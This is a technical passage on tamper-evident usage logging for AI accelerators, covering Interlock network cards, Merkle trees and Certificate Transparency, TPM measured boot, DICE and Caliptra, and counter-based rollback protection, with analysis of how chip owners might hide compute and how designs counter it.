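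A network card can't monitor traffic that stays on NVLink inside a server. This gap is small for large training runs, because eight H100s in one server, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would need about 40 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size therefore has to send traffic over the network. A greater concern is that an owner could replace the Interlock with an ordinary card and the accelerator would still work. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne pair a retrofitted design with an enclosure around the accelerator and the Interlock.

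The Interlock also doesn't solve the counting problem by itself. Petrie and Aarne assume that it has an up-to-date count of the operations its accelerator performs, and suggest getting this from performance counters, the kernels' code or power readings. If it uses performance counters, the verifier still needs to know who can reset them. As an independent check, the processor could repeat a random sample of the accelerator's declared calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 compute blocks on a Blackwell chip. This can expose false results, but it can reveal undeclared work only by showing that the declared work leaves too much of the chip's time unexplained.

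### Keeping a tally across the cluster

The Interlocks can combine their local counts into the itemized list by source described earlier. Each job starts with a power cycle long enough to clear the accelerator's memory, so results of uncounted work can't carry over. The Interlock then creates a new session identifier with a count of zero. It sends its whole list ahead of any data, and the receiving Interlock merges that list into its own, keeping the higher count for each source.

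Adding up single totals counted chip A's work twice in the earlier example, and no other rule for combining single totals would fix this. Suppose chip A has done 2,000 operations and receives data from chip B with a total of 3,000. If B did 1,000 operations on top of A's 2,000, the true combined total is 3,000. If B did all 3,000 itself, the true total is 5,000. A receives the same number in both cases. With a separate entry for each chip, B sends either "A 2,000, B 1,000" or "B 3,000", and A can compute the correct total.

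The list goes out before the data, so during a large transfer the accelerator could keep computing and add newer results that the list doesn't count. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne have the Interlock add an allowance to its count in advance. If A has done 2,000 operations and the allowance is 100, its list shows 2,100, and the Interlock halts the transfer if the real count passes that figure. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer ends. The allowance may make A's entry slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up, since each new count replaces the old one.

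An owner might also split a run into pieces and bring each result back in as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor inspect such data. They also suggest accepting it only after a delay, with proof that its hash existed when the delay began. If the limit for one job were 10²⁶ operations and the delay three months, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ by running jobs in sequence would take at least 30 months. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop an owner from splitting a run across clusters that work in parallel.

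The tally still depends on every Interlock in the cluster. For speed, each one encrypts its outgoing data with a single key that it shares with all its receivers. An attacker who breaks into one Interlock gets the keys of every device that sends to it, and can forge messages in their names. The higher-count rule stops a forged list from lowering an entry that a receiver already has, but the attacker can leave out sources the receiver has never seen. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each Interlock occasionally sign a hash of its recent traffic with its private key.

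## Hash chains and Merkle trees

A chip's signature protects a record once it has left the chip, but the owner's disk will hold 43,800 of these records, and any of them could be lost or swapped. Hash structures tie every record to the 32-byte log head.

### One link per record

The simplest structure is a hash chain. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀, and each new record updates it:

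hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

The newest value is the log head. The "hash of the previous record" field in the example layout builds a chain of this kind.

Suppose the owner edits record 503, the hour at top speed. The value h₅₀₂ stays the same because it depends only on earlier records. But all 43,298 values from h₅₀₃ to h₄₃₈₀₀ change, because each value is part of the input to the next. A verifier who kept the true head can recompute the chain, get a different result and conclude that something has changed, but can't tell from the head alone which record it was.

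Checking an early record takes nearly as much hashing as checking the whole log. To test record 503 against the head, the verifier needs h₅₀₂, the record itself and all 43,297 later records, because each one goes into the next hash. These records total 8.7 megabytes, which a laptop can hash in well under a second. A chain is therefore good enough for one chip's hourly log, and the chip only has to keep 32 bytes between records.

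*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares proof sizes for a server log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event belongs to the log takes 40 million hashes on average with a hash chain, or about 800 megabytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree.

### A tree over eight records

Ralph Merkle introduced hash trees in his 1979 doctoral thesis, according to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019). To build one over eight records, hash each record, then hash the results in pairs until one value remains:

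| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Leaves | L1 = H(0 ‖ record 1), and likewise L2 to L8 |
| Pairs | P12 = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2), and likewise P34, P56, P78 |
| Halves | Q14 = H(1 ‖ P12 ‖ P34), Q58 = H(1 ‖ P56 ‖ P78) |
| Root | R8 = H(1 ‖ Q14 ‖ Q58) |

The root is the log head. The leading 0 or 1 is a single byte that distinguishes records from the hashes above them. Without it, an owner could present the 64 bytes L1 ‖ L2 as a record. Their hash would be P12, so the fake record would appear to be in the log.

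Now suppose a verifier holds R8 and the owner hands over record 6. The owner also supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of L5, P78 and Q14. The verifier uses it as follows:

1. Hash record 6 to get L6.
2. Hash L5 and L6 together to get P56.
3. Hash P56 and P78 together to get Q58.
4. Hash Q14 and Q58 together, and compare the result with R8.

A false record 6 would give a different L6. To reach R8 anyway, the owner would have to find two inputs with the same hash at one of the four steps. The proof is 96 bytes, and the verifier never sees the other seven records.

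The order of the hashing also fixes the record's position. Record 6 is leaf 5 when counting from zero, which is 101 in binary. Each bit, read from right to left, determines where the next supplied hash goes, with 1 for the left and 0 for the right. A verifier who tried the same proof for record 7 (leaf 6, or 110) would join the hashes in a different order and get the wrong root.

### Showing that a log has only grown

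An inclusion proof involves a single head. A verifier who visits twice also needs to know that the log at the second visit extends the log at the first. Suppose the log had six records the first time, and the verifier wrote down its head:

R6 = H(1 ‖ Q14 ‖ P56)

By the second visit the log has eight records and the head is R8. The owner supplies a consistency proof, which in this case consists of Q14, P56 and P78. The verifier computes both heads from these hashes:

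- H(1 ‖ Q14 ‖ P56) must equal R6.
- H(1 ‖ Q14 ‖ H(1 ‖ P56 ‖ P78)) must equal R8.

If both match, the first six records are the same in the two logs, because both heads are computed from Q14 and P56, which commit to those records. If the owner had changed record 2 between the visits, Q14 would be different, and no single value of it would produce both heads.

The proof's length depends on where the old log ended. Going from four records to eight takes one hash, Q58, because the old head was Q14. Going from three to eight takes four: L3, L4, P12 and Q58.

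Few logs have a length that is a power of two. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) handles other lengths by putting the largest possible power of two in the left branch and splitting the rest the same way. For 43,800 records, the left branch holds 32,768, or 2¹⁵. A record in that branch needs 15 hashes to reach the top of the branch and one more for the rest of the tree. This total of 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, is the most any record needs, and the last record needs only nine. A consistency proof can be one hash longer, so its limit is 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

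The chip doesn't need the old records to add a new one. It keeps the hashes of the complete subtrees. This log never has more than 15 of them, which take up 480 bytes. The chip can store these hashes in ordinary memory, because it can check them by combining them and comparing the result with the head in its protected state.

A Merkle tree is most useful for the detailed kernel list. If the hourly record contained a plain hash of the whole list, an inspector would need all 36,000 of that hour's entries to check one. If the record contains a Merkle root instead, 16 hashes connect the entry to the hourly record, and at most 16 more connect the record to the head. The owner then reveals one entry and about a kilobyte of hashes. The proof can still leak a little information, because it includes the neighbouring entry's hash and the inspector could hash likely kernel descriptions until one matched.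 Adding a random value to each entry before hashing would prevent this.

### Auditing a logger nobody trusts

Crosby and Wallach designed their version, the history tree, for a logger that may be dishonest from the start. Such a logger is closer to a chip owner's position than the initially honest server in Kelsey and Schneier's design. In their model, clients with little storage create events and send them to the logger, which adds them to the tree and returns a signed head. Clients must behave correctly only while inserting an event. Auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible, collect the heads and demand proofs from the logger.

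For a usage log, the metering firmware would be the client, the owner's storage would be the logger, and the verifier would be the auditor. Crosby and Wallach require clients to pass each head to the auditors immediately, so that a client can't later help the logger rewrite history. A chip might not be able to do this, because its messages travel over the owner's network, where the owner can hold them back.

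The logger can recompute an old head from the current tree by treating all later records as empty and hashing up to the root again, so it can answer an auditor who holds that head. Crosby and Wallach stress that auditors have to ask, because a logger that knows nobody will ever check a certain head can tamper with the events under it. Every head therefore needs some chance of being audited, and auditors can save work by picking heads at random.

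Sampling records at random does not reduce how much of a hash chain an auditor must read, because moving from one head to a later one requires every record in between. A verifier who visits a chip once a year must read 8,760 records, or 1.75 megabytes, whereas a Merkle tree requires at most 544 bytes. The difference is trivial for one chip but amounts to 175 gigabytes a year for 100,000 chips.

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on one core of a 2.4-gigahertz desktop processor. They recorded four million events from their department's servers and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million.

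| Task | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Add an event and sign the new head | 1,750 |
| Add an event, with signing done elsewhere | 10,500 |
| Produce a consistency proof | 10,500 to 18,000 |
| Produce an inclusion proof for a recent event, held in memory | 8,600 |
| Produce an inclusion proof for any event, read from disk | 32 |

Signing took 83% of the prototype's processor time for each added event. Retrieving scattered data was limited by the speed of a 2009 hard disk, so a solid-state drive should do much better. The prototype used the SHA-1 hash function, but researchers produced a practical SHA-1 collision in 2017, so a new log would need a stronger and somewhat slower function. Even so, an hourly record, or ten kernel entries a second, is a small load. A chip's management microcontroller is slower than a desktop processor, but it has ample capacity for this.

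The history tree also supports searches. Crosby and Wallach give each event an attribute, combine the attributes of two neighbours at the node above them, and include the result in the hash. In a chip log, the attribute could be the amount of data a chip exchanged with neighbouring chips in an hour, and each node could carry the larger of the two values below it. An inspector looking for signs of training could ask for every hour above a threshold. The owner would return those hours along with a tree in which each omitted branch carries a maximum no higher than the threshold, so the inspector would notice if a busy hour were left out.

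The same technique lets a logger delete old entries under an agreed rule. In one simulation, Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from one server, which made up 1.92% of the log. The logger could use the remaining tree to prove that no event from that server was missing.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest use of these trees is on the web. A browser trusts a website because a certification authority has issued a certificate linking the site's name to its key, but an authority can mistakenly issue one to an impostor. The logs that Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified at Google make every certificate public, so the owner of a name can look for certificates they never requested.

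When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. At intervals it adds all the new entries to the tree and signs the new head, so one signature covers the whole batch. The tree is essentially Crosby and Wallach's history tree, except that theirs fills incomplete branches with empty markers. Meyer (2023), surveying such structures in *SoK*, considers the history tree strictly more complex and less efficient.

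*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies how to check each proof and lets logs adopt other hash functions. According to the 2013 specification, the trees avoid the need to trust logs blindly, but a log could show different trees to different clients. The 2021 version therefore requires clients to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms address this problem.

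In the original design, a log server computes each proof on request. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* instead divides the tree into fixed tiles, from which clients assemble the proofs themselves. A tile eight levels high holds 256 hashes and takes 8 kilobytes. A proof in a log of 100 million records needs three full tiles and a small partial one, about 24 kilobytes in all. This is many times larger than the proof alone, but full tiles never change, so any cache can store and serve them.

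Certificate logs have adopted the tiled form alongside the older one. In a June 2025 thread on the project's mailing list, *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs*, a developer points to the same checking code in a client for each form. A further redesign is under way because certificate lifetimes are getting shorter, which adds entries, and because quantum-resistant signatures are much larger. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, combines logging certificates with issuing them. An inclusion proof can sometimes replace the signatures altogether if the browser is up to date.

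Tiles would suit chip logs because the owner's storage would need no special software. The leaf hashes of 43,800 records fill 171 tiles and part of another, and one more tile covers the level above. Together they take up 1.4 megabytes. A verifier could check any record by downloading at most three files, about 14 kilobytes in total.

### Chains with shortcuts

An append-only skip list is a hash chain with extra links. In Maniatis and Baker's *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, record 8 includes the hashes of records 7, 6, 4 and 0, where 0 is the fixed start. In general, each record links back by every power of two that divides its number. A proof can then skip many records at a time.

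The proofs are longer than a tree's because they must include all the backward links of each record on the path. A proof linking record 1 to record 43,800 contains 22 records and 190 hashes, about 10.5 kilobytes in total. A tree's proof for record 1 contains the record and 16 hashes, which take up 712 bytes. Meyer shows that proofs in this kind of structure grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of records.

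Researchers also disagree about how strong a guarantee a skip list provides. Maniatis and Baker prove that a verifier who always follows the prescribed route can't accept two different records for the same position. Crosby and Wallach object that several routes lead to each record and that a dishonest logger could make them inconsistent, so an auditor new to the log has to read all of it. A tree has only one route from each record to the head, so designers of new logs have little reason to choose a skip list.

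### One head for many chips

A tree's leaves can be the heads of other trees. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with its own hourly log. Every hour, a site computer collects the chips' heads and builds a tree over them. Each chip has a fixed slot, so a verifier with the list of chips would notice an empty one. The head of this tree, the site head, is also 32 bytes. Because 2¹⁷ is 131,072, an inclusion proof from a chip's head to the site head needs at most 17 hashes. A proof from any record on any chip to the site head needs at most 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes.

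If every chip signs every hour, the site produces 4.38 billion signatures in five years. Signing only the site head each hour produces 43,800. Crosby and Wallach's desktop could check 1,900 signatures a second, so it would have needed 27 days to check the chips' signatures and 23 seconds to check the site head's.

But the owner runs the site computer, so it could sign heads that the owner invented. Its signature only helps the verifier detect whether the owner later presents different heads. The verifier therefore still needs a signature from inside each chip, or from a trusted processor with a protected link to several chips.

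A chip doesn't need to sign every record, because one signed head covers all the earlier records. A chip that signs once a day makes 1,825 signatures in five years, and an inspector who picks that chip may need to check only the latest one. Crosby and Wallach suggest the same approach for a busy logger, and estimate that signing one head in 16 would raise their prototype's rate from 1,750 to 17,000 events a second. But if a chip that signs daily loses power, up to a day's worth of its newest records will have no signature.

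### Rebuilding the log from scratch

None of these structures protects the head itself. The owner can compute hashes just as well as the chip can. To replace record k with a false version r′, the owner computes

h′ₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ r′)

then corrects the running totals in the later records and hashes them in turn, up to a new head h′₄₃₈₀₀. If the chip had really produced r′ and those later records, it would have arrived at exactly the same hashes. A check that looks only at the records and their hashes therefore can't reject the rewritten log without also rejecting an honest one. The same argument applies to a tree. If the false record leaves the totals alone, for instance because it only relabels a job, the owner of a tree needs to recompute just 17 hashes or fewer.

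If a log's owner alters an entry and recalculates the hashes, only something outside the structure can expose the change, such as a signature that the owner can't produce or a copy of the true head held by someone else. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* notes that an auditor of its logs who has no record of past heads can't detect that somebody has recalculated the whole tree.

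Suppose the owner has extracted the chip's signing key and can sign the new head and every altered record. The verifier last recorded the head after record 30,000. The owner can't change the first 30,000 records without detection, because the consistency proof from that head would fail, but can rewrite the other 13,800. The proof will still succeed, since it only checks that the first 30,000 records are unchanged. If the verifier had never seen a head, the owner could rewrite the entire log.

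An owner without the key can't alter a signed record, but can delete the last 13,800 records and present the genuine signed head from hour 30,000 as the latest. Every remaining hash and signature will be valid. If the owner can also return the chip to its state at that hour, the chip will sign a new set of records from hour 30,001 onwards. Whether the owner can reset the chip this way depends on where it stores its head.

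Meyer objects to the term "append-only log" for such reasons. Nobody can prevent the keeper of a log from starting a second branch, and others can only detect it afterwards by comparing heads.

A log that combines several protections can still contain false records if one party controls the signing key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes a system that records what AI agents do and seals each record with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. In his tests, the system rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried, but he states that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

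## Measured boot and the TPM event log

Most PCs and servers already have a security component, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), that can store a log head where the owner's software can't overwrite it. Nearly all PC and server makers use TPMs, according to *HyperEnclave* (2022). Some TPMs are separate chips on the circuit board, and others run as firmware inside the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specification.

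One of a TPM's main jobs is to reveal whether somebody has changed the software that starts a computer. In measured boot, each program in the startup sequence hashes the next one and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM before handing over control. The TPM therefore receives the hash of any bad code before that code can interfere, but unlike Secure Boot, measured boot doesn't stop the code from running.

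### The extend rule

A TPM has 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each of which holds one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register with a new measurement:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

The PCR follows the same rule as a hash chain, and its value is the log head. But a verifier can't tell from this 32-byte hash alone which programs ran, so the computer also keeps a TPM event log, which lists each measurement with a short description. A TPM has very little memory, so the event log sits in the computer's ordinary memory, where an intruder can edit it.

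A small example shows why editing the log doesn't help the intruder. It replaces SHA-256 with a toy hash that multiplies the old register value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0, and the computer loads its firmware, then a bootloader (a small program that loads the operating system), then the kernel (the operating system's core).

| Event | Measurement | Calculation | Register afterwards |
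|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 31 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 87 | 31 × 412 + 87 = 12,859 | 859 |
| Kernel | 630 | 31 × 859 + 630 = 27,259 | 259 |

Suppose the bootloader was malicious and the intruder deletes its line from the log. The verifier replays the two remaining events, starting from 0. The firmware gives 412, and the kernel then gives 31 × 412 + 630 = 13,402, which is cut to its last three digits, 402. The TPM reports 259, so the log is false. Listing the kernel before the bootloader doesn't work either, because that order gives 549.

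An intruder could cheat the toy hash by replacing the last two events with a single invented measurement of 487, because 31 × 412 + 487 = 13,259, which also ends in 259. With SHA-256, finding such a replacement is infeasible in practice.

### The quote and the verifier's checks

The verifier can't read the TPM directly, so it sends a nonce and asks for a quote. The TPM signs a hash of the chosen PCRs together with the nonce, using an attestation key it generated internally. Each TPM also has an endorsement key from its manufacturer, which the verifier uses to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. *Peacock* (2026) explains that a TPM can't sign quotes with the endorsement key.

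Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, list three checks that the verifier then makes:

1. The TPM's signature on the quote is valid, and its certificate leads back to a trusted manufacturer.
2. Each entry in the event log matches the hash of a known component.
3. Replaying the log produces the register values in the quote.

The verifier must also confirm that the quote contains the nonce it sent. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a problem of this kind in an open-source project for checking attestation evidence.

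A successful replay proves that the event log agrees with the register, but a program that nobody measured appears in neither. Lacko and Švenda built a tool that records every command passing between a virtual machine and a software TPM. By comparing this recording with the event log, the tool can detect entries that somebody dropped, added, changed or reordered, but it can't detect a component that the virtual machine never measured. Similarly, checking a chip usage log for consistency can't reveal work that its meter missed.

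### From startup to running programs

Linux can continue measuring software after startup through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The kernel hashes each application before running it, extends PCR 10 with the result and adds an entry to a list. A verifier who has checked the kernel's own measurement has some reason to trust the list.

IMA produces far more entries than startup does. Lacko and Švenda observed that it can add hundreds of measurements, which may not fit in the memory set aside for the event log, so the kernel provides them in a separate file. A verifier who receives only the event log can't explain the value in PCR 10. systemd, which starts background services on most major Linux distributions, creates the same problem. Its later measurements go into another file, and before version 255 (2023) they appeared only in the system's general journal.

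The computer also has to keep the list's old lines, because the verifier needs them all to replay the register from its starting value. A verifier who saved the replayed value at the last check could start there and read only the newer lines. New lines can arrive while the computer is answering, so the verifier replays the list one line at a time until the result equals the quoted value. The quote does not cover any later lines.

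If a computer starts ten programs in an unpredictable order, PCR 10 can end up with any of 3,628,800 values (10 factorial), so a verifier can't compare it with a single correct value. The verifier has to replay the list and look up each program in a catalogue of approved hashes, and every software update adds new hashes to that catalogue.

Even the startup measurements can change for harmless reasons. Lacko and Švenda ran 1,000 startups for each version of systemd from 245 to 258 (2020 to 2025). They found that the early versions extended PCR 8 without documenting it, and that version 251 moved this measurement to PCR 12. In one test on Fedora, an expected measurement in PCR 12 was missing, and another in PCR 15 appeared only after they changed a setting. They conclude that such inconsistencies prevent reliable attestation on the affected systems.

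### Two failures of measured boot

The first program in the measured boot chain has to measure itself, or at least the firmware that contains it. *BIOS Chronomancy*, by Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues, examined this code on a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop. A 51-byte change to the code was enough to make infected firmware send the TPM the measurement of clean firmware, even though the TPM itself worked correctly.

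According to Butterworth and colleagues, the laptop met neither the TPM specification for PCs nor US government guidance. They also noted that every such starting program they had seen was in rewritable firmware. Their fix was timing-based attestation, which relies on the extra time infected firmware needs to forge a correct answer. Monfared and colleagues' timed puzzles for GPUs use a similar idea.

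The Trusted Computing Group (2013) replied that its specifications had always required a secure update process for this code, and that the PC in question predated government guidance from 2011. This defends the specification, but a verifier has to check the machines that manufacturers actually built. Separate hardware, such as Google's Titan chip, can instead measure the firmware as the processor reads it. Ten years after the laptop finding, the security blogger mjg59 (2023) wrote in *Roots of Trust are difficult* that many platforms still offered no way to prove that they had started the expected code.

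The other failure involved sleep mode. A TPM loses power when a PC goes to sleep, so the operating system first commands it to save its registers, and the firmware commands it to restore them on waking. The TPM 2.0 specification was not clear enough about what should happen if there was no saved state to restore. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) tested 11 PC configurations. On all six with TPM 2.0, an attacker who controlled the operating system could return the registers to their starting value without restarting the computer, so the registers no longer proved what had run since startup.

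None of the five configurations with the older TPM 1.2 had this flaw. Four of them put the TPM into a failure mode, which a remote verifier can recognise, and the fifth kept its register values. One Dell model was vulnerable with a TPM 2.0 but safe with a TPM 1.2, even with the same firmware version in both tests. Han and colleagues recommended changing the specification so that a TPM 2.0 also enters failure mode when it has nothing to restore. PC makers also had to update their firmware, and Intel and Dell were preparing patches when the paper came out.

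The tests found a different kind of error on a Gigabyte PC. Its event log listed two events that the firmware never sent to the registers. Replaying this log would give values that don't match the registers, even if nobody had tampered with the computer. In a treaty inspection, a bug like this on thousands of chips could look like cheating, so the verifier would need to test the logging firmware on its own chips beforehand.

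### DICE, SPDM and Caliptra

A server's TPM doesn't automatically record which firmware its GPUs are running. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard way for one component to request another's certificates and signed measurements. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) proposes that a computer's startup firmware use SPDM to check each attached device and record the result in the TPM.

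The device also needs a key to sign its answer. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a method for deriving keys from the firmware itself. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes the ingredients, a secret unique to the device and measurements of its firmware. In outline, the calculation is:

secret₁ = F(device secret, hash of firmware 1)

secret₂ = F(secret₁, hash of firmware 2)

F is a one-way function, so firmware 1 can't recover the device secret. Each stage uses its secret to generate keys. If an owner loads a different version of firmware 1, then secret₁, secret₂ and all keys made from them change, so the new firmware can't sign as the old one. Nvidia's H100 derives its attestation key in much the same way. With a TPM, the verifier learns about the firmware from register values, whereas with DICE the key itself depends on the firmware.

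Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that combines these pieces in one block that designers can build into their chips. Microsoft says it founded the project with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains the code, lists data-centre CPUs, GPUs, network cards and storage drives among Caliptra's targets. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and creates its chain of DICE identities in less than 200 milliseconds.

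Caliptra starts in three stages. Permanent code checks the signatures on two pieces of firmware. The first piece derives the DICE identity of the second, which then answers requests from the rest of the chip. The chip measures its other firmware and settings and passes the results to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. Caliptra can also sign on behalf of the processor that answers SPDM requests.

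CHIPS Alliance published version 2.0 of the Caliptra specification in July 2025. In October, it announced the hardware design for version 2.1, with signatures and key exchange that should resist quantum computers. Microsoft reports broad adoption since the first release, but it is one of the project's founders. The specification's list of committed uses includes Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips, but no Nvidia GPU, although Nvidia helped to write the specification. Work continued in 2026, and CHIPS Alliance lists speakers from Nvidia, Intel and Marvell, among others, for sessions on Caliptra and a related project at an October conference.

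Ansari notes that flexHEG's designers recommend Caliptra or OpenTitan for their checking processor. Caliptra would suit a verifier because CHIPS Alliance intends companies to use its code unmodified, so inspectors could examine one design instead of one per company. However, its firmware interprets each request and decides whether the sender may make it, according to *Mjolnir*, and a mistake there could let an owner misuse the signing keys. Caliptra's specification also does not cover attacks that involve opening the chip, which a government evading a treaty might attempt.

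### Why a usage log needs more than a PCR

A simple usage log could use the same extend rule, with hourly records in place of measurements. The root of trust would extend a register with each record, the owner would store the records, and the verifier would ask for a quote and replay the stored records.

The verifier's second check no longer works, though. A verifier can compare a kernel's hash with a catalogue of approved kernels, but nobody knows in advance how many operations a chip should perform in a given hour. The checks on running totals have to replace that comparison.

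Measured boot records a program before it runs, so a malicious program can't prevent its own measurement. But a usage record covers work that has already happened, so the metering firmware has to withstand interference from the owner's software for the whole period the record covers. A measurement made at startup can't guarantee this, because an attacker may exploit a flaw in the firmware after it has loaded.

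The biggest difference is that PCRs return to their starting values when a computer restarts. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) describes their contents as a record of everything since the most recent boot. This suits measured boot, because a restart also reloads all the software, and the verifier is checking what is running now.

Suppose a chip keeps its usage log this way and loses power after record 30,000. The register resets to zero, and the remaining 13,800 records extend it from there. At the end of the five years, the owner hands over only those 13,800 records, and the replay matches the quote because the register no longer reflects the first 30,000. Only an earlier quote, or a record count kept elsewhere on the chip through the power loss, could reveal the gap.

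A TPM has some memory that survives a power cut, including counters that only go up and storage areas that software can extend like a PCR. The proposal for checking devices with SPDM uses one of these areas, so the results remain after a restart. A usage log could keep its head in such an area if the TPM were inside the accelerator. A TPM elsewhere in the server would depend on messages that cross the owner's hardware.

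Without such memory, the chip could save its head to the owner's disk and use it as the first entry after a restart, which would continue the chain across power sessions. But the owner could return a month-old head whose signature is still valid, just as they could return an old running total, and the log would then be missing that month.

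## Rollback protection without on-chip flash

Suppose a chip has written record 504, with a running total of 1,508.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The owner copies the external memory where the chip saves its state, then runs the chip at top speed for a week, bringing it to record 672 and a total of 2,113.0 × 10¹⁸. The owner switches the chip off, writes the old copy back and switches it on again.

The chip finds its own valid signature on the saved state, loads the old head and total, and numbers its next record 505. The hashes link, the totals add up and no sequence number is missing, although 168 records are gone. The only trace is a one-week gap between the timestamps of records 504 and 505, and the owner can say the server was off for repairs. Rolling back about 16,500 chips this way would hide 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold.

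Secure hardware protects a program only while it runs. Once the power is off, an attacker can replace the program's saved state with an older version without leaving a trace. Chockler and Gotsman describe this general problem. A signature doesn't prevent it, because a signature proves who made the data but not that the data is the newest version. Saving a version number with the state doesn't help either, because the attacker restores the old number along with the old state.

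A single counter that the owner can't turn back would stop this. The chip writes the counter's current value into each saved state before signing it. When the chip starts, it accepts a saved state only if the value in it matches the counter. If the counter has reached 672, the chip rejects Monday's copy, which carries 504.

### Why the counter has no obvious home

Flash memory keeps its contents without power and can be rewritten many times, so it would be the natural place for a counter. It stores a bit as electric charge trapped behind insulation, which has to be fairly thick or the charge leaks away. Writing to it takes roughly ten volts, while the smallest modern transistors run on less than one volt and use much thinner layers. Building both on one chip adds many manufacturing steps. Few chip factories offer embedded flash below about 28 nanometres, and AI chips use far more advanced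 processes.

Public documents show that Nvidia's H100 has access to some protected memory. According to Nvidia's product brief, a companion chip on the board provides rollback protection for the GPU's firmware. In a 2024 paper on licensing, Petrie infers that secure memory must hold the lowest permitted firmware version, but he couldn't tell how much of that memory is free. An hourly log changes 8,760 times a year, far more often than the firmware version, which changes a few times a year.

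A chip designer can still use one-time fuses, a separate chip that has flash, the accelerator's own volatile memory, or the memory of other machines.

### Fuses that count up

A fuse counter needs one bit for every step because a blown fuse cannot be reset. Binary counting would need far fewer bits, but it has to clear some of them, such as the three cleared in going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000). The chip instead blows its fuses in order, and the number of blown fuses is the count. O'Gara and colleagues call this unary counting and consider it practical only for rare events, such as licence activations.

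Blowing one fuse every hour for five years takes 43,800 fuses, and blowing one every day takes 1,825. Petrie guesses that an existing AI chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. With 100, the chip can blow one fuse every 18 days over the same period.

New chips could have many more antifuses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits across a chip, each of which blocks some essential operation until it receives a fresh licence. One variant gives each circuit 2,000 antifuses, enough for a new licence every day for five years. An hourly usage counter would need about as many antifuses as 22 of these circuits to run for the same period, so the shortage mainly affects existing chips.

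If a chip's counter advances only with recorded work, the owner can roll back the log without being detected. Suppose the chip blows a fuse after every 18 days of running. The owner can copy the saved state just after a fuse blows, run the chip for 17 days, then restart it from the copy, which resets the 18-day count. The owner can repeat this indefinitely without using another fuse. To prevent this, the chip should also blow a fuse each time it starts. Because it loads saved state only at startup, every rollback then uses a fuse, and the fuse count is an upper limit on the number of restarts.

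With that rule in place, the step length determines how many restarts an owner needs to hide a given amount of work. Hiding a week takes one restart with 18-day steps, eight with daily steps and 169 with hourly steps. Restarting every hour would make a training run very slow, and the restarts would show up in the fuse counts. But with only 100 fuses and 18-day steps, an owner who rolled the chip back every 17 days could hide more than four and a half years of work.

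Honest owners restart chips too, for maintenance or after a fault, and each restart uses up a fuse. Once none are left, the chip must either stop or mark every later record as unprotected against rollback.

Antifuses also need a high voltage for writing. In Petrie's design this voltage comes from outside the security circuit, probably from a charge pump that several circuits share, and he warns that an attacker might be able to disable the source. An owner who cut off this voltage would freeze the usage counter, and every state saved after that would carry the same number. The metering firmware should read each fuse back after writing it, and halt the chip if the fuse hasn't changed.

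### A counter in a separate chip

A small companion chip can use an older manufacturing process, so it can contain flash. Many storage parts already include a counter that resists replay. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting stored data in the cloud, notes that the eMMC standard for soldered flash storage has had a Replay Protected Memory Block since version 4.4. Some of the flash chips that hold a computer's firmware have a similar counter.

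The wires between the accelerator and the flash run across the owner's circuit board, so the two parts need a way to recognise each other's messages. The factory writes a secret key into the flash once, and the flash never reveals it or accepts a replacement. The accelerator holds the same key, either in fuses or by deriving it from its own device secret. Suppose the counter stands at 30,000 when the chip finishes a new record:

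1. The accelerator sends a command to raise the counter from 30,000, with a message authentication code computed from the shared key.
2. The flash checks the code and confirms that its counter is at 30,000, then changes it to 30,001.
3. The accelerator sends a nonce and requests the current value.
4. The flash returns 30,001 and the nonce, with an authentication code covering both.

The owner can record all three messages, but replaying the first does nothing because the counter is no longer at 30,000. An old reply fails because it contains the wrong nonce. The owner can still block the messages, so the accelerator must not assume that the counter has advanced. The order in which the chip saves its state and raises the counter also matters, because the power could fail between the two steps.

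An eMMC block can hold data as well as a counter. If the chip stores the 32-byte log head there and reads it back with the same protection, it doesn't need to match counter values at startup.

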